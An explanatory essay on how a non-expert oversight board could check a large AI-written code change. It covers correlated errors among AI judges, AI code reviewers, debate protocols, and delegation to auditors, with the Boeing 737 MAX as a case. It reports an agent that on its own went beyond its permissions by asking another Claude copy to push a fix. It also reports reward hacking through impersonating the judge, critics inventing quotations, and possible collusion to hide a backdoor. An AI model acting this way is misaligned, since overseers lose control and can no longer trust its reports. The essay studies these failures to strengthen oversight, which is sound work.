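If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they are both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.5, halfway between independent and identical. The full measure also accounts for whether they choose the same wrong answer and how confident they are in it.

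Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. Presumably, a judge doesn't recognise a mistake it would have made itself.

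They also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different developers. If this continues, AI reviewers will become more alike just as people depend on them more. The study used only multiple-choice questions, and all of its models are now old. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same association between accuracy and shared errors. In one of its datasets, two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

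Later work has estimated how many independent reviewers a panel is really worth. If every pair of *n* reviewers has the same correlation ρ between their errors, the standard formula is:

*Effective number of reviewers = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)*

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which made them worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.21 among ten judges, which made them worth 3.5 independent ones. Under the formula for the effective number of judges, that number can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, where ρ is the average correlation. With a correlation of 0.39, even a thousand AI judges would be worth fewer than three independent ones.

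*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports the highest correlation, an average of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. Part of that correlation comes from the nature of forecasting rather than from shared blind spots, because when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

Correlations of 0.21 and 0.39 make a second reviewer less useful, but they are far from 1. By the formula given earlier, two reviewers that each miss 11% would jointly miss about 3% at the lower correlation and 5% at the higher. A second AI reviewer could therefore still catch more than half of what the first misses. These correlations come from judging answers, and they could be higher or lower for searching code for faults.

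How the reviewers' opinions are combined also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. A model that is alone in being right loses the vote, but it can prevail over the other 14 if reviewers instead have to demonstrate their findings to a person, for example by making the program fail. Several AI reviewers are therefore likely to be more useful as sources of comments that people can check than as voters.

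None of these correlations would hold for an author who is hiding something, because they are averages over ordinary errors. A hostile author with access to the reviewers could keep rewriting the harmful file until all of them passed it.

### Making reviewers less alike

One reply to the objection is to use reviewers that differ from one another. Clinton writes that Anthropic's narrow reviewers "do not share biases and blindspots", but he gives no measurements, and specialised instructions don't make two copies of a model independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that changing the model family, the instruction style or the random seed used in training didn't eliminate shared errors. In one dataset, though, errors were noticeably more correlated among judges from the same family than among judges from different families. It therefore makes sense to use reviewers from more than one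 developer, but not to treat them as independent.

Another reply is that a reviewer's role matters even when the reviewer and the agent are the same model. OpenAI points out that an agent trying to finish a task is under pressure to treat approval as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should go ahead. Anthropic goes further and removes the agent's explanations from what the classifier reads, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. This also improved the classifier's performance on overeager actions.

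*Broken by Default* (2026) supports the idea that models can recognise faults in code they have just written. When asked to look for security problems in 89 pieces of their own code that a mathematical tool had proved vulnerable to attack, models correctly identified 70 (79%). The result shows that models reviewing code can use knowledge they didn't use while writing it. But every piece was vulnerable, so a model that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored 100%. The test therefore doesn't measure how well such a reviewer would separate good code from bad.

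AI systems with different roles also have to be kept separate. Clinton describes an agent at Anthropic that investigated incidents and had no permission to change code. After a model upgrade, it contacted, on its own initiative, another copy of Claude that could write code and asked it to push a fix. A human review stopped the change. A board that relies on one AI system to check another should therefore control whether the two can communicate.

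A third approach is to make the code easier to check rather than change the reviewers. Winninger (2026), in *Steerability via constraints*, planted 11 backdoors in two versions of a 500-line Python program. One version followed ordinary coding habits. In the other, automatic tools enforced strict conventions, such as declaring exactly which values each function may accept and return, and the rules the code must obey were written next to it. A small AI model then reviewed each function several times, each time checking one narrow point, such as whether the function matched its description.

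The model caught 6 of the 11 backdoors in the ordinary version and 9 in the strict one. With a simple documentation lookup tool, it caught 9 in the ordinary version and 10 in the strict one. The strict version caused a few false alarms, and the ordinary version caused none.

Winninger calls the experiment preliminary, and with 11 backdoors the differences could be due to chance. With an earlier method of review, the model did slightly worse on the strict version than on the ordinary one. Still, the idea fits Christiano's advice to refuse code that is hard to follow. A board could require such conventions and have a computer reject any change that breaks them before a person or an AI reviewer reads it. Unlike adding another AI reviewer, the conventions would also help human readers.

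### When people trust the reviewer too much

An AI reviewer can make a person less careful. OpenAI's researchers call this a serious risk because teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. Trębacz said in her talk that some people were already relying on the reviewer this way. At the company He and colleagues studied, human review became less common while AI review spread to most pull requests.

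Whether this does damage depends on what the AI reviewer is bad at. Suppose a person reading alone catches 40% of faults, an AI reviewer catches 60% of honest errors but only 20% of concealed harm, and their misses are independent:

| | Honest errors caught | Concealed harm caught |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 40% | 40% |
| AI reviewer and a careful person | 76% | 52% |
| AI reviewer and a person who now catches only 5% | 62% | 24% |

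The organisation in the last row would see fewer bugs than before and conclude that the AI reviewer was a success, even though the organisation had become considerably easier to deceive. These numbers are invented, but they show why an oversight body can't use a falling bug count, which OpenAI cites as an encouraging sign, to judge whether its members still read closely enough. The body could reduce the problem by having members record their own objections before they see the AI reviewer's comments.

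*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes someone who had to trust AI reviewers because she couldn't do the checking herself. She had no formal training in software engineering, but had used coding agents to build a platform that a healthcare practice relied on for notes, scheduling and payroll. One agent wrote the code, a separate agent reviewed it, and others periodically audited the system. She tested each change in a private copy of the platform before deciding whether to release it. The agents had no access to the practice's real data.

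This worked well for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved as she wanted. The worst failures were in the parts she could know about only through reports:

- Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed.
- An audit stopped running, and nothing reported a failure.
- One report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result, so missing checks vanished from the total.
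- A monitor mistook legitimate long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

The operator responded by having known failures recreated to see whether the checks would detect them, and she stopped trusting a test just because it passed. Ferris and Bonilla conclude that the reviewers and monitors were useful, but that nobody could treat their outputs as ground truth. This is one case, reconstructed from two interviews and six months of records, and it can't show whether her methods reduced the number of faults. The reviewing agents also came from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code.

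An oversight body could easily receive a report like the one with the missing checks. If an AI reviewer skipped 500 of the board's 5,000 files because of a technical fault, it could truthfully report that every file it reviewed had passed, yet there would be a one in ten chance that it had never opened the harmful file. A member can find the skipped files without reading code by asking for the list of files the reviewer examined and comparing it with the list of files that will run.

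## Debate and other procedures that help a weaker judge

A board member who can't follow the code will also struggle to tell whether an AI reviewer's warning about it is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed adding a second AI system that argues the other side. Two equally capable systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A person reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Developers train both systems on these verdicts, and because one's win is the other's loss, each is rewarded for attacking its opponent's weakest claim.

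The proposal depends on the claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and his co-authors leave that claim to be tested by experiment.

### One disputed point in a code change

Suppose an AI system claims that its 500,000-line change never deletes a customer record unless an authorised employee has requested it. A critic objects that a function in one file deletes records when two settings are both on. The system replies that the function first calls a library routine (ready-made code) that confirms the employee's authority. The critic answers that the routine also accepts blank names. The system cites the library's documentation, which rules this out, and the critic responds that the documentation describes a newer version than the one on the company's servers. A board member can look up the version number in a minute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator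 Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a very similar example.

The member has read almost none of the change. She trusts that the two systems picked the point on which the rest depends, assuming that either would have raised a better argument if it had one. Irving and colleagues compare the judge in a debate to an amateur who watches two professionals play Go and can't judge their moves but can count the score at the end. If the critic loses, though, the board learns only that this critic had no winning objection.

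### What optimal debaters could prove

The theory behind debate concerns PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer given unlimited time but only as much memory as a fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE contains all of NP and probably much more. Irving and colleagues show that if both debaters play optimally, a judge who can do only quick calculations will reach the right answer to any question in PSPACE.

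For example, suppose a system claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a trillion. It must also state how many there are below half a trillion, which implies a count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the critic says which. The system then splits that half the same way, and so on. After 40 rounds the dispute is about a single number, and the judge can check for herself whether it is prime.

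Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, work out how little the judge has to read. In one version, a debater writes out a whole calculation and the other points to a single step that doesn't follow. The judge then needs to inspect at most this many bits, or zeros and ones:

*log₂(number of steps) + 3*

For a calculation with a billion steps, that is 33 bits, of which 30 identify the step and three let her check it.

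These results require a critic that always finds the wrong step. Irving and colleagues call their theorem an analogy because no real AI system plays optimally, and the 33-bit calculation assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. A critic may lose to a dishonest debater if it knows the total is wrong but doesn't know which half to challenge.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that this problem arises in practice. They had people debate physics questions in front of human judges, and found fixes for several ways of cheating. In one, a dishonest debater said something ambiguous and later claimed whichever meaning helped. Their fix for AI debaters is to save a copy of the system that made the statement and let the opponent question it. The copy isn't told which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't tailor its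 answer.

They found no fix for what they call *obfuscated arguments*. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it is a product of smaller numbers, but nobody knows what they are. A dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but can't say which without finding a factor. The dishonest debater can likewise say that a step in the honest proof must be wrong, but that he doesn't know which.

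Barnes and Christiano think judges could learn to recognise that trick. The physics debates were more worrying, because it seemed possible to build an obfuscated argument for every question they had studied. A debater defends a wrong answer with a natural-sounding claim that has about an even chance of being true, then supports that claim the same way. After many repetitions, the argument can rest on many false claims, and the debater may not know which ones are false.

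Checking a few random steps of an argument rarely helps, for the same reason that a small sample of files rarely includes the harmful one. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough for a random search to find a flaw or robust enough to survive a few flaws.

The claim that 5,000 files are all harmless is hard to check through debate. A critic that can't locate the harmful file can only say that each file has a small chance of being harmful. A deliberate backdoor makes the problem worse, because its author may know exactly where it is and the critic may not.

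### Full documentation or probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed one solution, *doubly-efficient debate*, in 2023. It requires the debaters to write out the whole argument in steps that a person can judge. An honest debater can then win with a realistic amount of computing, even against an opponent with vastly more. The drawback is that the written argument can be very long. For example, the author of a pull request would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the human-readable form of a computation can be too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own version is short.

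*Prover–estimator debate* (2025) keeps the exchange short by changing the critic's job. The prover breaks its claim into smaller ones. The estimator states how likely each is to be true, without having to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge. The prover gains from a challenge only if it is right about the direction of the error.

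Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither system knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and the prover gains little. If the prover obscures the next level in the same way, the error shrinks to one point. The estimator therefore wins when neither side can locate the flaw, so the prover gains nothing by making its argument obscure.

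Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average, with computing effort not much greater than the prover's. For an honest prover to win, it has to know the answer to every smaller claim, and its argument has to be *stable*. This means that for some small number ρ:

*Chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × largest chance that any one smaller claim is wrong*

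If two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works, for example, the conclusion that most studies support it has a ρ of 4. (The first version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. A revision in July 2026 corrects it.)

The board's question is close to the worst case. A single harmful file overturns the claim that all 5,000 are harmless, so ρ is 5,000. The paper's guarantee of less work than the full written argument holds only when ρ is much smaller than the number of claims. If the rules assumed a smaller ρ, the estimator could defeat an honest author by assigning every file a slight probability of being harmful.

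For code, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the author supply enough tests that the case for the code doesn't depend on any one of them. This should work well for ordinary errors, but not for a hidden trigger.

### Smaller tasks and simpler solutions

Debate is closely related to *recursive decomposition*, which *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) calls "factored cognition". A person splits a hard task into parts, and keeps splitting them until she can do each one in a manageable time. *Iterated amplification* uses the same idea to train models. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Barnes explained that one model learns to imitate a person doing small tasks. Another then learns to imitate a person who hands parts of a problem to the first model, and so on, until a single model does the work of a huge tree of people.

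The board could split its own question into 5,000 questions, one for each file. But if each answer had a 99.9% chance of being right, and errors were independent, the chance that all 5,000 were right would be less than 1%. Questions about single files would also miss harm spread across several files. Barnes and Christiano think obfuscated arguments may limit both this approach and debate.

*Prover–verifier training* makes the work itself easier to judge. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a strong model to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a much smaller model could check. They rewarded the strong model for correct solutions that convinced the checker, and separately trained a "sneaky" version to write wrong solutions that fooled the checker. The checker learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. People working under time pressure also became better at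 checking the honest solutions.

The model's accuracy improved only about half as much as that of a model trained purely to get the right answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) add in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that this training aims at reasoning that is easy to follow, which isn't the same as a true conclusion. An oversight body might still gladly accept the smaller gain in accuracy. The training would in effect build Christiano's advice, to refuse code that is hard to follow, into the model that writes the code.

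### Experiments with human judges

The 2018 paper tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple program that saw only the few pixels the debaters chose to reveal. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Much of the work from 2022 to 2024 used reading comprehension tasks. In the best-known experiment, by Khan and colleagues (2024), the debaters could quote from a story that the judge couldn't see. Human judges answered 60% of questions correctly without help and 88% after a debate, while AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer, often a wrong one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that when people played the consultant, many of the judges' errors happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant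 evidence.

When judges could see all the material themselves, those assisted by debate did not consistently do better than those who answered alone. An oversight body falls between judges who can see all the material and judges who can't, because its members can open any file but can't read them all. A debater would help them mainly by quoting the relevant lines.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides in three turns of up to 100 words each. About half the participants started with the wrong general belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy was about 49% after participants heard a single advocate.

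Some of that improvement could come from people changing their answers more or less at random, because the debate group began below the 50% that guessing between two answers would give. With only about 100 people in each group, 57.6% also isn't clearly better than guessing.

Panels did somewhat better. A majority vote after the debate was right 62.5% of the time, and a confidence-weighted vote was right 65.3% of the time. Discussing the question after the debate didn't improve the judges' accuracy. Confidence was also more informative than in the experiment with silent faults. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up little more than a quarter of the total.

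*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetoric could sway the judge. Each of 369 people read one debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most versions, one side used needless jargon, logical fallacies, extra length, or an early claim meant to bias how people read the rest. These tricks supported the true accusation in half of these debates and the false one in the other half. On average, they moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

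The researchers kept only debates in which the trick had already swayed at least one of six AI judges, so a typical trick may be less persuasive. But training a system to win debates would select for persuasive tricks in much the same way.

### AI judges, code and training

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a weaker judge, using 976 programming-contest problems and 120 logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a second copy of that model agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. For comparison, the judge also heard from the proposer alone. Adding the critic helped for both pairs of models tested on puzzles, but for only one of the three pairs tested on code. Where it helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often.

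Success seemed to depend on the critic being better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and on the judge checking what the critic said. In the unsuccessful pairs, judges checked much less once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise its objection instead of testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but board members could plausibly do the same.

A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. For ordinary errors, a board may therefore gain little by using a full debate instead of one good AI critic.

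Rebuttals may matter more when debate is used for training, its original purpose. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained text impersonating the judge or an opponent. Its accuracy eventually fell while its scores kept rising.

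With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and held up as training continued. Accuracy reached 77.3% with training on the correct answers, which overseers usually don't have. With a weakened judge, adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further.

The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words to get these results, because without a limit it won almost every debate by writing at length. They think a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it. However, a short limit can also stop the critic from explaining a subtle fault. The critic routinely invented quotations when it faced the weakened judge, and the judge was easily swayed. An oversight body could prevent this fabrication by having a program check every quotation against the locked files.

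Weak judges may do better with a less combative format than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average than with debate, while stronger judges did about 3% worse. This format gives a judge little protection if both models make the same mistake.

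### When the system is much stronger than its overseer

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well oversight would work as the gap in ability grows. They had AI models play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. They rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess:

*Chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(opponent's lead ÷ 400))*

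An overseer rated 400 points behind in a game would win about 9% of the time. General ability helps more in some games than in others, so the researchers fitted a separate trend for each side of each game.

They also considered chains, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every link has to hold. Three links that each hold 80% of the time make a chain that holds 51% of the time. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, with the best number of links, they estimated these success rates:

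| Game | The overseer's task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest figure, but a judge guessing at random would score 50%. The estimates generally fall further as the gap widens.

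Backdoor Code is the game closest to the board's problem. The opponent had to add a fault that passed the program's tests, produced a wrong result on one chosen input, and escaped the overseer's notice. The 10% figure is a projection from the fitted trends. In the games the models actually played, even the strongest opponents did not win much more than 50% of the time against the weakest overseers.

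The models are also old, and people would often have found the backdoors obvious. The trend is more worrying than the number, because greater ability helped the opponents more than it helped the overseers. The main reason was that stronger models produced working backdoors more often, though these were no harder to spot.

### What the board would still take on trust

With debate, the every-member rule could apply to the disputed point. Each of the five members could look up the library version, read the few lines of code around it and vote, perhaps within an hour. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the AI researcher Samuel Bowman describes a more ambitious hope, that the person ends up fully understanding why an answer is correct and hardly defers to the model. Members who settled one point about a library would fall well short of that, because they would understand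 the last step but trust the procedure for everything before it.

How much harm the board catches would depend on the critic as well as on its members:

*Detection rate = chance that the critic raises the real fault × chance that the board then rules for the critic*

If the critic raised 55% of harmful faults and the board ruled correctly on 80% of those, the board would catch 44% of harmful faults. Even if it ruled correctly every time, it would catch only 55%.

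The formula also assumes that the critic is trying to win. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced systems might collude to deceive the judge, and in many designs both debaters are copies of the same model. Two colluding systems could argue fiercely over a harmless point and never mention the harmful file, and the debate would still look thorough to the board.

As with AI reviewers, it would help to use a critic from another developer and to stop the two systems from communicating privately. The board could also test the critic with planted faults, but a critic that recognised the test could report them all and still stay silent about a real fault.

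## Delegating the check to experts and outside auditors

*Delegation* means relying on another party's check in place of one's own. People who authorise what they can't judge have trusted other people more often than a procedure such as a debate between AI systems. For example, a health minister who licenses a medicine relies on trials that others ran. Delegation gives up the every-member rule, because most board members no longer inspect the code, but they can still inspect whoever does.

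### Colleagues, staff and auditors

The simplest arrangement is for the board members who can read code to check it for the rest. This costs little, and the people who check the code are also accountable for the vote. But if one member reads all 500,000 lines, the board still waits ten months. Her colleagues may also find it awkward to test a fellow member they can't dismiss.

A technical staff that reports to the board is faster because it can divide the files. Twenty programmers reading 250 files each would finish in about 83 hours, or two weeks of full-time work. The advanced programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment resolved 57% of silent faults. At that rate, the programmer who got the harmful file would miss the harm 43% of the time. Giving every file two readers would double the hours and reduce the chance of a miss to 18%, provided the readers' errors were independent.

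Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, in *How to design an AI ethics board*, point out that many directors work part-time and rely on what management tells them. They argue that directors therefore need an independent ally inside the company, such as its internal auditors. An oversight body whose staff answered to the developer's managers would lack such an ally.

An outside auditor examines the system and certifies that it meets some standard. An auditing firm with many clients has a longer record for members to judge, and it has seen how other companies handle the same problems. But it starts out knowing less about the system than the company's staff, and it sees only what the company shows it.

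Members who can't read code can still check a good deal about any of these delegates:

| | What members can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | How many deliberately planted faults the delegate finds | Skill at finding kinds of harm that nobody thought to plant |
| Independence | Who appoints, pays and can dismiss the delegate; shareholdings and past employers | Friendships, a shared outlook, hopes of future work |
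| Record | Faults that surfaced later in work the delegate had approved | Faults that never surfaced |
| Method | Files read, hours spent, notes written, requests for access that the company refused | How attentively the delegate read |

Independence is easiest to check in an outside auditor, because the auditor's contract and investments are documented. A board can tell its own staff what to record, so their methods are the easiest to check.

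### Why delegates fail

Economists study these arrangements under the name *principal–agent theory*. A principal, here the board, hires an agent who knows more than she does and may want different things. (The word "agent" in this theory means a person or firm acting for someone else, not an AI system.)

One failure is *hidden effort*. An auditor who skims the code can write the same clean report as one who reads it closely, and because harm is rare, the report will nearly always turn out to be right. The usual remedy is liability, which makes the auditor pay for harm she missed. Reading properly then pays only if:

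*Chance of a harmful file × detection rate × penalty for missing it > cost of reading properly*

Suppose a proper audit costs a firm $100,000 more than skimming and catches a harmful file 80% of the time, while skimming catches nothing. If one change in 1,000 contains a harmful file, the penalty for missing it has to exceed $125 million for the proper audit to make financial sense for the firm. The penalty has to be higher still if some missed harm never comes to light. Few audit firms could pay that much.

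An auditor has a *conflict of interest* when she gains from giving a particular answer, often because the company she audits chooses and pays her. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that measured this effect in pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Factories there hired their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For about half of the factories in the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund, had engineers repeat some of the measurements, and later added a bonus for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers combined these changes, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed, but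 an oversight body could adopt all of them.

*Capture* happens more slowly. A delegate who works with the same company for years may come to see problems as the company does, or hope for a job there. Rotating delegates limits this. US law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step down after five years. But a new auditor needs time to learn the system, and someone who wants to hide something harmful could wait for the changeover.

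### Planted faults

Planted faults can deal with hidden effort far more cheaply than liability alone. Suppose the board in the example above secretly adds one file with a known fault to every change before the auditor receives it. She now faces a fault in every change instead of one in 1,000, so a penalty of just over $125,000 for missing it makes careful reading worthwhile. A careful auditor would still miss the planted fault one time in five, so her fee would have to rise by about $25,000 to cover the expected penalties.

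The results also measure the auditor's competence. If she finds 15 of 20 planted faults, her detection rate is probably near 75% but could plausibly be from about 51% to 91%. To show with 95% confidence that it is above 90%, she would have to find 29 of 29 planted faults.

Harlan Mills of IBM proposed in 1972 that programmers use planted faults to estimate how many real ones a program contains:

*Real faults in total ≈ real faults found × planted faults ÷ planted faults found*

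An auditor who finds 15 of 20 planted faults and 6 real ones has probably missed about two real ones. This estimate assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, which is reasonable if the board bases the planted faults on honest mistakes from past incidents, but a poor assumption if a skilled author has hidden the harm. If the auditor finds no real faults, the estimate of missed faults is zero even if a harmful file is there.

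Airports test their baggage screeners in a similar way. Software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of ordinary bags and records whether the screener notices. Undercover tests are harder to pass. In 2015, testers from the US Department of Homeland Security got banned items past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, according to ABC News. The number of items screeners confiscate in a normal year could not have revealed this failure rate, because nobody knows how many items they miss.

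The person who plants the faults must also keep the list of them secret and remove every one before the code runs, so she is another delegate the board has to trust.

### Two rivals and a weak referee

Another remedy is to hire rival auditors. For calculations, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) show in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* that a client who can't run a long calculation herself can pay several servers to run it, and can always identify the right answer if at least one server is honest. This method is called *refereed delegation*.

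A majority vote would need most of the servers to be honest. If each of three servers independently has an 80% chance of being honest, there is a 90% chance that most of them are honest, but a 99% chance that at least one is.

Suppose two servers run the same program of a billion steps and report different results. The client now acts as referee:

1. She asks each server for a fingerprint of its memory halfway through. A fingerprint is a short code that will almost certainly differ if anything in the memory differs.
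2. If the two fingerprints match, the servers first diverged in the second half. If not, they diverged in the first half.
3. She divides that half in the same way and repeats the question. After about 30 rounds, she reaches a single step. The servers agree on the memory before it and disagree on the memory after it.
4. She runs that one step herself and rejects any server that got it wrong.

This resembles the debate about counting prime numbers, except that the honest server only has to report its own work truthfully. It doesn't have to find a flaw in its rival's argument, so a dishonest server gains nothing by making its own work obscure.

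*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to training AI models. A referee finds the first training step on which two companies differ, then the first operation within that step on which they differ, and repeats only that operation. Repeating it takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

Refereed delegation works only if honest companies get identical results down to the last digit. Ordinary hardware doesn't guarantee this, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. The researchers wrote software that fixes the order, which took about 60% more computing for one small language model. Since at least two companies do the same work, the client pays at least double. A cryptographic proof that a single company did the work correctly costs at least 10,000 times as much as the work itself.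 Refereed delegation is already in commercial use among competing companies, according to *Refereed Learning* (2025).

The guarantee fails if every server is dishonest. If they all give the same wrong answer, there is no dispute, and the client accepts it. If they give different wrong answers, she exposes all but one server and accepts the remaining server's answer.

An oversight body could use refereed delegation to check claims about calculations, such as a developer's claim that it ran a million tests, or that the program that will run was compiled from the code the auditors read. But judging whether a file is harmful isn't a calculation with fixed steps. Two honest auditors can disagree about it, so a dishonest auditor could pass off a false answer as an honest disagreement.

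The board can still borrow the idea by having two rival firms label every file separately, then spending its own time on the files they label differently. But it would miss any harmful file that both firms cleared.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people and led to several official investigations into how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated its checks. The FAA certifies new aircraft designs, but for decades it has let manufacturers' employees do much of the work for it. It used to appoint these employees individually. In 2009, it authorised Boeing to run a unit that selected and managed them. The unit eventually had about 1,500 members, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw it.

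At first, the FAA delegated 28 of the plane's 87 certification plans to Boeing, according to a 2020 timeline by the Department of Transportation's inspector general. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91.

MCAS, the software at the centre of both crashes, pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the plane had two. Boeing first designed MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016, the company extended it to low speeds and let it move part of the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6.

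The inspector general found that Boeing did not send the FAA any certification documents describing this change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who approved the level of pilot training told investigators that they didn't.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in its final report of September 2020, describes what people inside Boeing knew:

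- In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and he called the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The committee found that Boeing had kept this from the FAA.
- In 2013, Boeing employees worried that describing MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and pilot training. They decided to present it to outsiders as part of an existing system, and a Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA agreed.
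- In a company survey in 2016, 39% of the unit's members who responded reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading on Lion Air Flight 610 activated MCAS repeatedly. The plane crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, after another false reading activated MCAS, and 157 people died.

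Boeing's delegates had a conflict of interest because the company they were checking paid their salaries. The House committee also documents cases where FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, which looks like regulatory capture. An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), found that separate groups had received information about MCAS in fragments, which made it hard for anyone to recognise the system's full effect.

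Many people at Boeing and the FAA could have understood the danger from a few sentences of explanation, without exceptional expertise. But the people who knew the facts had too little reason to tell the people who made the decisions. Even a non-expert overseer could have asked what had changed since the last review, or whether one broken part could bring the plane down.

Erpenbach, in *Board Oversight of AI*, recommends similar questions for boards of companies that use AI. She warns that an approval can stay on file while the system's role changes, and she wants boards to treat significant updates as a reason to reopen the approval.

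Delegation continued after the investigations. A special committee appointed by the Department of Transportation concluded in January 2020 that it was effective and that the FAA should keep it. US airlines had an excellent safety record under delegation, and checking everything would have required a far larger regulator. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that kept delegation but required the FAA to approve individual members of the company units that do the delegated work and forbade company managers to interfere with them.

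### Auditors for AI companies

Illinois is the only US state that has passed a law requiring AI developers to hire outside auditors. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). From 1 January 2028, large developers of the most advanced models will have to hire an independent auditor every year. Violations of the law can bring penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million if repeated.

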